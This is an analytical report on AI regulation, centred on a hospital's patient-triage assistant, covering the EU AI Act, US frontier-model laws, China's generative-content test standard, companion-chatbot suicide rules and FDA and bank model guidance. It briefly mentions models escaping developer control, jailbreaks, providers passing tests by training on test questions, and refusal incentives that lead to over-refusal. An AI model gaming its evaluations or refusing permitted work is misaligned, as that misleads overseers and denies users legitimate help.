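Suppose the hospital subscribes to a general chatbot meant for office work, instead of buying a specialised assistant, and sets it up to sort patients' messages. Under Article 25(1), the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. It would also become the provider if it put its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modified one.

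The chatbot company then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the hospital comply by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. Read literally, this exception also cancels the rule that releases the chatbot company from the provider's role, but its closing words suggest that legislators meant it to cancel only the duty to cooperate.

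Terms that forbid high-risk uses can also keep the chatbot company from counting as the provider of a high-risk system. According to a legal update on Mondaq, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. The intended purpose also depends on sales material and technical documentation, so a ban in the terms of use would be unconvincing if the company advertised the same chatbot to emergency departments.

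Such terms give less protection to a company that supplies only a model. Neither Article 53 nor Article 25(4) makes an exception for developers that forbid high-risk uses. A developer could still argue that it never agreed to supply a component for a high-risk system, and the Act does not clearly settle whether it would have to sign an agreement anyway. The supplier should not rely on winning that argument, because building the product would break the developer's terms and the supplier could lose access to the model. Before starting work, the supplier should check that the terms allow medical triage and, if they do not, get written permission.

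### US laws that enforce a developer's own promises

California's SB 53, included in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

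Several developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, and a company can usually abandon a voluntary policy without legal consequences. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose such a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test the safeguards before it releases any model above a certain capability level. Releasing such a model without those tests would break the law, even though SB 53 itself does not require them.

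But the developer chooses the thresholds and can change the framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty may also encourage vague drafting, since a promise of "appropriate expert review" is harder to break than a promise of three named tests.

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. The details below for New York's RAISE Act come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and those for Illinois' SB 315 come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

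| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty to follow the framework | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
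| Annual independent audit under this law | No | No | From January 2028 |

These laws do not cover the hospital's problem. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Even if the assistant missed hundreds of emergencies over several years, those failures would not count as such an incident. The hospital could not sue under these laws either. In California, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits.

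The transparency report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model may still help the supplier. The report must state the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. If Polish is not listed, the supplier knows it has to test Polish messages itself or exclude them.

### What an independent audit adds

A published framework has limited value if outsiders cannot tell whether the company follows it. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (statute quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended.

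The developer must give the auditor the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, identifies material deviations and assesses internal controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

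The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with lenient thresholds can pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also objects that there is no standard audit method, no recognised auditing profession and no agreement on what counts as evidence, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. This is a serious practical objection, especially where a framework is vague, but auditors could still establish facts such as whether a promised test took place before release.

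New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). When Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, it was the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In September, California enacted two more laws on independent assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405. Comparisons from the summer predate these laws, so developers should check both for new duties.

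### Federal law and the White House accord

Federal law could override, or pre-empt, these state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where that happens. Wilson Sonsini reported in July 2026 that the California and New York laws had faced no federal challenge, but considered the Illinois law more exposed because of its audits. An executive order issued in June favoured voluntary cooperation with companies over "overly burdensome regulation".

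The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These provisions resemble those in the Illinois law, but they are not legally enforceable. A company that dismissed its auditor would owe no penalty under the accord, whereas from 2028 a large developer that did so could face a fine in Illinois.

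The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a large developer included the accord's commitments on catastrophic risk in its published framework, SB 53 would require the developer to keep them until it changed the framework.

### Whether developers should answer for more

The best argument for placing more responsibility on developers is that only they can correct the model. If a model misreads patients who play down their pain, every supplier that uses it has to find the fault and work around it, whereas the developer could correct it once for everyone. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, argued in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act* (2023) that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, because this would leave the burden on firms without the access or resources to reduce the risks.

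Developers reply that they do not know what customers will do with a model. OpenAI took this position in a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME published the following year. It said GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The New York law makes some allowance for developers' limited knowledge. The signing statement reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lets a developer explain in an incident report what it does not know about a model that an unaffiliated company has modified.

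The hospital's example partly supports the developers, because a model has no failure rate for triage until the supplier and the hospital decide what counts as an emergency, write the instructions and set the score at which a message goes to the nurse. A developer held responsible for the result might forbid medical uses, leaving hospitals with weaker models or none.

This argument is much less persuasive against duties to disclose known faults, give notice of new versions and provide access for testing. The developer controls all three and can provide them without foreseeing every use. When a customer turns a company's general chatbot into a high-risk system, the amended Article 25 requires the company to disclose known faults and provide access for testing, but the company can avoid both duties by forbidding high-risk uses. That exception is too generous to a company that knows hospitals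 are using its chatbot for triage and keeps selling it to them.

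## Rules that set a pass mark or name a required response

The EU AI Act lets providers choose their own limits, and the US laws on frontier models hold developers to promises they wrote themselves. Some rules are more specific about behaviour. A Chinese standard sets minimum test scores for models. Laws in California, New York and China prescribe how a companion chatbot should respond when a user speaks of suicide. The EU has banned AI systems that make certain sexual images. The hospital's assistant probably falls outside all of these rules, but a buyer drafting its own demand can learn from how they work.

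### China's test for generated content

GB/T 45654-2025 is a Chinese national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are listed under "socialist core values", which covers violence, pornography, incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including harm to their physical or mental health. The last two apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information. A high score therefore partly measures political conformity, and a buyer outside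 China should not read it as a general safety score.

The provider assembles three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. Testers then draw a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to judge and 1,000 for software to judge | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
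| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes or removes it. This may be why the standard allows up to 100 unsafe answers in 1,000. Users may see fewer because a provider can filter the output, but the standard sets no pass mark for the answers that reach them.

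The third bank of questions prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. Such a model would produce nothing unsafe and would also pass the second test, but it would fail the third, which must include questions on China's political system, ethnic groups and history, as well as on gender, age and health. The standard does not define a refusal, so a provider might count a vague reply about a sensitive event as an answer. A provider of a specialised model may leave out subjects that the model does not cover, but must then add questions on those subjects to the ones the model refuses.

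The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined, so a medical chatbot could pass despite doing badly on the risks that matter most in medicine. Suppose a provider tests one with 2,000 questions. Only 20 have to concern harm to someone's health, 20 grossly inaccurate content, and 20 content that doesn't help the user. The chatbot could fail all 60 and still score 97% if it passed the rest. The standard also requires providers of medical, counselling and financial services to have safeguards that suit the risk and the setting, but it doesn't set them a higher pass mark. A score of 90% on prepared questions is also a much looser requirement than the hospital's limit of 1 missed emergency in 1,000.

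The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. Its practical force comes from China's filing system. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), providers of recommendation and content-generating algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file those algorithms with the authorities. The standard is aimed mainly at generative services with the same kind of influence, and its introduction states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. A provider that ignored it would probably have to persuade the regulator in some other way. The 90% mark is in the main text, whereas the two refusal marks appear only in an appendix of reference methods.

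A provider could also pass with an unsafe model. It can write its own test questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then testing it again, but doesn't require different questions for the second test. CSET also considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

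### Companion chatbots and users who speak of suicide

Companion chatbots imitate a person and maintain a relationship with the user over time. California, New York and China all regulate how these chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, but only China clearly requires the response itself.

California's SB 243 allows a company to offer a companion chatbot only if the company maintains "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must include "a notification to the user that refers the user to crisis service providers". ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the law.

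An operator without a protocol is in breach even if nothing has gone wrong. A breach is much harder to establish if the operator has a sound protocol but the chatbot overlooks one user's message. That user's lawyer could argue that an operator who fails to send the notification is not maintaining the protocol, but the law's wording makes operation conditional on the protocol, not on each notification.

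The operator must publish details of its protocol. A California Legislature analysis summarises an earlier version of the bill, which would also have required regular independent audits and an annual count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Legislators later replaced the audits with self-reporting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must now report the number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. Without knowing how many users needed a referral, the office cannot tell from this count whether a chatbot caught nearly all of them or missed most.

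New York's law, which has applied since 5 November 2025, requires an AI companion to contain "a protocol to take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline, "upon detection" of a user's suicidal thoughts.

California's referral requirement depends on what the user expresses, while New York's depends on what the system detects. If a user writes "I won't need my flat after Friday" and the system detects nothing, New York does not require a referral. The dispute would then be about whether the operator made reasonable efforts to detect such messages. Mitrani reports in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Users cannot sue under the New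 York law, but injured users in California can sue under SB 243.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the approach of both states with China's draft rules. It describes the states' approach as a procedural defence, in which users decide how far to take the relationship and the law intervenes only against extremes such as suicide. China's Interim Measures on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, go further.

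According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must "generate calming content and encourage seeking help" when a user shows extreme emotions. If the user's life is in danger or the user faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and "promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact". Providers must ask for such a contact in advance.

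These duties arise once the provider discovers the user's condition. But Article 13 separately requires the provider to identify risks to users promptly, according to the full text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation. A provider therefore can't excuse itself simply by saying that its software detected nothing. Article 8 also forbids content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide, and it makes no exception for a provider that took reasonable care, so as written it imposes an outcome duty. Latham & Watkins expects providers to comply through output filters, moderation and checks on training data, none of which can exclude all such content.

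The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final Article 13 does not contain this requirement. But a call to a relative can cause similar harm, for instance if that relative is the reason for the user's distress.

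Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how they recognise and handle users in extreme situations. Provincial authorities review the reports on paper every year and can inspect providers on site. But the Measures set no detection rate. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still calling for supporting standards.

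董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable users too narrowly and want a user's mental condition to count as well. The Measures have special rules for minors and older people, so an adult with severe depression gets the general protection of Article 13 but no tailored service.

China's fine for a violation that endangers someone's life or health and causes harm is at most RMB 200,000, or about $30,000. A provider fined at New York's maximum rate would owe that much in two days. The Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would worry a large company far more than the fine.

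The Measures exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as customer service and question answering, so an assistant that sorts a hospital's messages would probably be out of scope. They would cover a chatbot that offers ongoing emotional support, and if it provides health services, it must also follow the health authorities' rules.

California also regulates health chatbots through AB 489, which forbids developers and deployers to state or imply that a licensed health professional provides the AI's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. An explicit claim is easy to prove from a transcript, but an implied one, such as a chatbot calling itself "Dr Anna", is more open to argument.

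### What "reasonable" does to the EU's ban on sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For general-purpose systems, the ban requires less than a guarantee that no such image will ever appear, although Euronews (2026) seemed to describe one when it wrote in May that developers of large models would have to build "permanent safety blocks into their core software".

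According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, one part of the ban covers systems whose purpose is to create such content, and another covers systems that a provider puts on the market "without reasonable safety measures to prevent such creation". A company selling a general image generator can therefore point to its safeguards as a defence if users misuse the product, but a company selling an app that undresses people in photographs cannot.

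One forbidden image from the general image generator does not prove a breach. The authority has to show that the company's safeguards were not reasonable. A company with no safeguards can be in breach even if nobody has yet used its system to make a forbidden image. Because the rule requires "reasonable" safeguards, it imposes a duty to take precautions rather than a ban on a result, and the company's liability depends on what it could have been expected to do.

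Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* reports that Parliament's earlier text would have exempted companies with "effective safety measures". Every successful attack would then have been evidence that the measures did not work, whereas the final wording lets a company admit that an attack succeeded and still argue that its precautions were adequate. AlgorithmWatch's civil-society paper *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) called for something close to this, arguing that providers with appropriate measures should not be liable when third parties misuse their systems or jailbreak them (trick them into ignoring their rules).

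The standard still rules out some excuses. Suppose an image generator refuses a request to undress a woman in a photograph when the user writes in English but complies when the user writes in Polish. The provider could have found that fault with a simple test, so it would struggle to argue that its measures were reasonable. An attack that took specialists weeks to develop would be easier to excuse, at least until the method became public.

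Lawyers have begun to suggest which measures are reasonable. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises providers of image, video and audio models to filter their training data and use classifiers on both inputs and outputs. The European Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they could read its final view of what compliance means. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi complains that legislators rushed the ban and added it through the wrong procedure.

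Breaches can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the first day, however, the Commission acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission requested information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on how they were limiting the spread of such apps. The requests were not findings of a breach.

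Nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. These sites should be easy cases for enforcement because their purpose is plain. One obstacle is that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' continued availability shows that a precisely worded prohibition has little effect until someone is in charge of enforcing it.

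### Which rules an inspector can check

The three designs give an inspector different things to look for, and leave a provider different ways to comply in form only.

| Design | Easy to check | What it misses | How to satisfy it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark, as in GB/T 45654-2025 | Whether the scores reach the required percentages | Weak performance on a subject with few questions | Write easy questions, or train the model on the questions in the test |
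| Required response or protocol, as in the companion laws | Whether a protocol exists and whether an explicit mention of suicide brings up a hotline number | Users who only hint at suicide | Publish a protocol that reacts to a short list of obvious phrases |
| Ban with a "reasonable measures" test, as in the EU | Whether the provider sells the system for the forbidden purpose or has no safeguards at all | How often the safeguards fail | Install a filter and document it without measuring what gets through |

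The hotline message is the easiest of these to verify. An inspector can open an account, type an explicit statement of suicidal intent and see within a minute whether the referral appears. Checking whether a Chinese provider telephones an emergency contact takes more preparation, because the inspector has to stage a crisis and supply a contact who knows about the test. In both cases the inspector learns most by varying the wording, since a chatbot that reacts to "I want to kill myself" may not react to a less direct sign, such as a message about giving away a pet.

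Two Chinese providers that both score 94% may have answered entirely different questions, so their scores may not be comparable. A regulator could solve this by testing every model on its own secret bank of questions. It would have to replace the questions regularly, because providers could collect them from their logs after each round of testing.

### The cost of refusing too much

Only the Chinese standard sets a numerical limit on excessive caution. The companion laws and the EU ban penalise a provider for doing too little, so it is often safest for the provider to intervene too much. A companion chatbot could show the hotline number whenever anyone mentions death, including a user who is grieving for a parent or writing a crime novel. One unnecessary message does little harm, but people who see it every day may stop reading it. In China a false alarm can lead to a call to the user's family,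 and users who fear that call may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

The provider of an image generator might similarly be tempted to make it refuse to draw any human body. The generator would then hardly ever produce a forbidden image, but medical illustrators and art teachers could no longer use it. The EU ban does not discourage such broad refusals, so the provider's only reason to avoid them is the loss of customers.

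The Chinese limit of 5% cannot be applied directly to the hospital, because the number of errors it allows depends on the number of messages. An assistant that wrongly forwarded 5% of the hospital's 196,000 routine messages would send the nurse 9,800 extra messages a year, more than twice the number of real emergencies. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many messages the nurse can read promptly.

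## Rules for medicine, banking and uses the law calls high-impact

Regulators of medical devices and banks assessed software long before language models existed. They ask what a product is for, then look for evidence that a particular version does that job. This approach suits an insulin calculator, but it is much harder to apply to a model that will attempt almost any task and that its developer may replace within months.

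### When the hospital's assistant is a medical device

In both the US and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis of the advice themselves. The FDA updated its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the change could allow wider use of language models in radiology. The exemption is unlikely to help the hospital's supplier, because the assistant answers patients directly and no professional reads most of the messages.

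Many companies stay outside the rules by giving their products a non-medical purpose. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work. The hospital's supplier might try to do the same by calling its assistant an inbox organiser, but the hospital wants software that recognises emergencies, and promising that gives the product a medical purpose.

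The EU sorts medical devices into four risk classes by their intended purpose and inherent risks, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal to amend the rules. Under the existing rule for software, a product that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa. It rises to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and to class III if the decision could kill them. Independent notified bodies assess devices in all three classes, so a triage assistant in any of them would also be high-risk under the EU AI Act.

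Read literally, the rule could put the hospital's assistant in class III, because a missed heart attack can be fatal. There is precedent for a lower class, since Infermedica (2025), a Polish health-software company, announced class IIb certification for a platform that includes a triage module. The supplier should settle the class with a notified body before planning its tests, because a higher class brings closer scrutiny of the clinical evidence.

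### What the FDA accepted as evidence for a diabetes app

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, shows how much depends on the stated use. Patients report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take, based on a treatment plan that a healthcare provider has set up for each patient.

The FDA cleared the app in December 2025 through its 510(k) procedure, which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. UpDoc chose an existing insulin-dose calculator for the comparison. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company submitted software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The application summary that the FDA (2025) published with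 its clearance letter states that UpDoc did no clinical testing.

The app makes few clinical judgements. The provider chooses the starting dose, the maximum dose, the glucose target and the rule for adjustments. The app does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the app follows the plan. If the plan does not cover it, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

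The hospital's supplier could not rely on the same evidence. Its assistant has to judge from a patient's own words whether the patient is in danger, and a comparison with a dose calculator does not test that judgement. The FDA's public documents on UpDoc do not give an error rate even for the simpler task of recording what patients say. A clearance also cannot replace a promise in the hospital's contract. The FDA told UpDoc in its letter that its device centre does not evaluate information about contract liability warranties.

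### Whether regulators have authorised a language-model device

UpDoc bills its app as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe says a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

The FDA's documents refer to a "Conversation Service" but never mention a language model. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics could not establish whether UpDoc's announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Perhaps the FDA sees the language model as a way of entering data into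 a dose calculator, which would make both statements defensible, but the public record does not settle the question. A supplier should not cite UpDoc as proof that the FDA accepts triage by language model.

The position in the EU is clearer. In April 2025 VDE (2025), a German technology association that had worked on the project, announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed, which uses a language model to support medical professionals' decisions, as a class IIb medical device. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, the system searches a database of validated medical sources and answers with references. Tandem Health says in *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* that its product, which helps with clinical documentation, was the second based on a language model to reach class II.

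The evidence that persuaded the notified bodies is harder to find, because EU law requires makers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIa or IIb software. A hospital considering such software should therefore ask the maker for its clinical evaluation, including the number of cases and the errors in each group of patients. A professional using Prof. Valmed can also check the references before acting, whereas nobody would check the hospital assistant's replies to messages it classified as routine.

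### Agreeing on updates in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. For some of these changes, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the tests for each and the results required. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that comply with it without another submission.

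UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change, including new default settings, additional insulin products and new ways to enter data. The FDA reports that the updated software must pass 100% of its automated tests. Data imported from another source must exactly match what a patient would have typed in, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. If UpDoc makes a significant change outside the plan without a new submission, the device becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and selling it is illegal.

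Such plans are still fairly uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, and only 12 of the records mentioned such a plan.

Requiring every test to pass works for insulin arithmetic because each calculation has one right answer. For detecting emergencies, the supplier would have to propose how many may be missed in a set of real messages and a limit on false alarms. The supplier might then treat different changes as follows.

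| Change to the hospital's assistant | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| New layout for the nurse's queue | Include it in the plan, with a test that nurses still notice every forwarded emergency |
| Support for Polish | Include it only with tests on real Polish messages, and send Polish messages to the nurse until the assistant passes |
| New version of the language model | Propose a full repeat of the triage tests, though the FDA may insist on a new submission |
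| Advice on changing medication | Make a new submission, because the intended use has changed |

UpDoc's plan lists new languages among improvements to the user interface. That may be reasonable for translated instructions, but a new language changes the messages the hospital's assistant has to understand, so it could change how many emergencies the assistant misses.

A new model version is the hardest change to plan for. The supplier can't test it until the model's developer makes it available, and the developer may withdraw the old version before the supplier has finished testing the new one. A change control plan therefore works only if the supplier's contract requires the developer to keep the old version available for long enough.

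### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

The FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that its usual methods may not suit generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports the agency's concern that a generative device may accept too many different inputs and produce too many different outputs for makers to test a representative sample. The FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

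The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. Its maker would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists ways to do this, including testing on past patient data, having clinicians judge the answers, and shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output. The hospital could have the assistant classify every message for several months while nurses continued to read them all, and so learn which emergencies the assistant missed without putting those patients at risk.

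The proposed risk framework rates a device on how independently it acts and how much harm an incorrect output could cause. The hospital's assistant would rate high on both. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also raises the problem of weighing missed emergencies against unnecessary escalations in triage, but does not commit to an answer.

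Lenz mainly criticises the FDA for not discussing how makers should specify what a generative device must do, although acceptance criteria ought to come from that specification. In the hospital's case, this means nobody has explained how a supplier should justify an acceptance limit of 1 missed emergency in 1,000 instead of 1 in 500.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that it has made similar suggestions before but has been reluctant to act on them. A pilot called TEMPO already goes some way in this direction, as the FDA does not intend to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation against selected makers of devices for certain chronic conditions. According to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health), two participants use generative AI, and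 all must report how their devices perform in real use.

Later monitoring is a poor substitute for earlier testing if nobody can see the errors. Monitoring the hospital's assistant would reveal its failure rate only if staff kept sampling the messages it had not forwarded.

### How a bank can test a model it cannot inspect

Banks face a related problem when they buy a model whose vendor keeps its workings secret. US regulators set out how banks should manage such risks in SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced it. They also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

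The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) retains validation, an assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validation normally takes place before a bank first uses the model, and it has three parts. Suppose a bank buys a conventional statistical model that predicts which borrowers will repay. The bank examines whether the design and data suit its own borrowers, compares the predictions with what borrowers did, and keeps checking as its customers and the economy change. People with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the work.

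The guidance applies the same principles to a vendor's model even when the vendor withholds code, data or methods. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and either validate the model or have outsiders do so. If the bank can't examine the theory behind a model, it may compare the model's results with those of other models. It should also document and justify any adjustments it makes to suit its business.

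These steps let a bank judge a secret model by its results, but they may not provide the specific reasons that US credit law entitles rejected applicants to receive. A bank could show that a model predicts repayment well and still be unable to use it to reject applicants, because nobody can tell why it gave a particular applicant a low score.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the general expectations on risk management still apply to these tools, and reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, a bank has detailed advice on validating an ordinary credit-scoring model but only general expectations for a language model that does the same job. A bank would be sensible to apply the three parts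 of validation to both.

The guidance is weaker than a legal duty, even for the models it covers. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A vendor's claim that its language model "complies with SR 11-7" should carry little weight because the regulators have withdrawn that document and excluded such models from its replacement.

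### What the laws on high-impact uses require

Other rules depend on the kind of decision AI influences, whatever the industry. For US federal agencies, the main text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI counts as high-impact under the memorandum when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The triage assistant would probably meet that definition if a federal hospital for veterans used it.

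The agency must then follow minimum practices. It has to test the system before use in a way that reflects expected real-world results, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. It must also train staff, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. If the vendor withholds the model, the agency can test it by sending it questions and observing the answers. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must stop using the AI for that purpose, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The officer may grant one if following a practice would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

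The duty to stop makes M-25-21 stricter than much official guidance on AI, but the memorandum sets no maximum failure rate. A hospital that skipped the impact assessment would clearly be in breach, while one that completed every step and still missed 1 emergency in 50 could argue that it had complied.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, calls AI "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Companies must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. They must also be able to explain results, but only as far as is technically possible. These are process duties. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

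Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to regulating results. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, loans and healthcare. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to apply from January 2027. The new law appears to concentrate on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. Because the law has changed so often, a supplier should check the enacted text before promising to comply with it. A duty to explain unfavourable decisions would also do little for a patient whose emergency the assistant missed, since the patient may not know that the software made a decision.

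### Fitting a general-purpose model to a narrow approval

General-purpose models fit these rules badly, partly because developers cannot easily describe the limits of a model's use. The hospital's assistant may receive a question about parking, a photograph of a rash and a description of a stroke in the same hour. Its behaviour can also change when someone alters the model, the instructions or the filters, even if its stated purpose stays the same.

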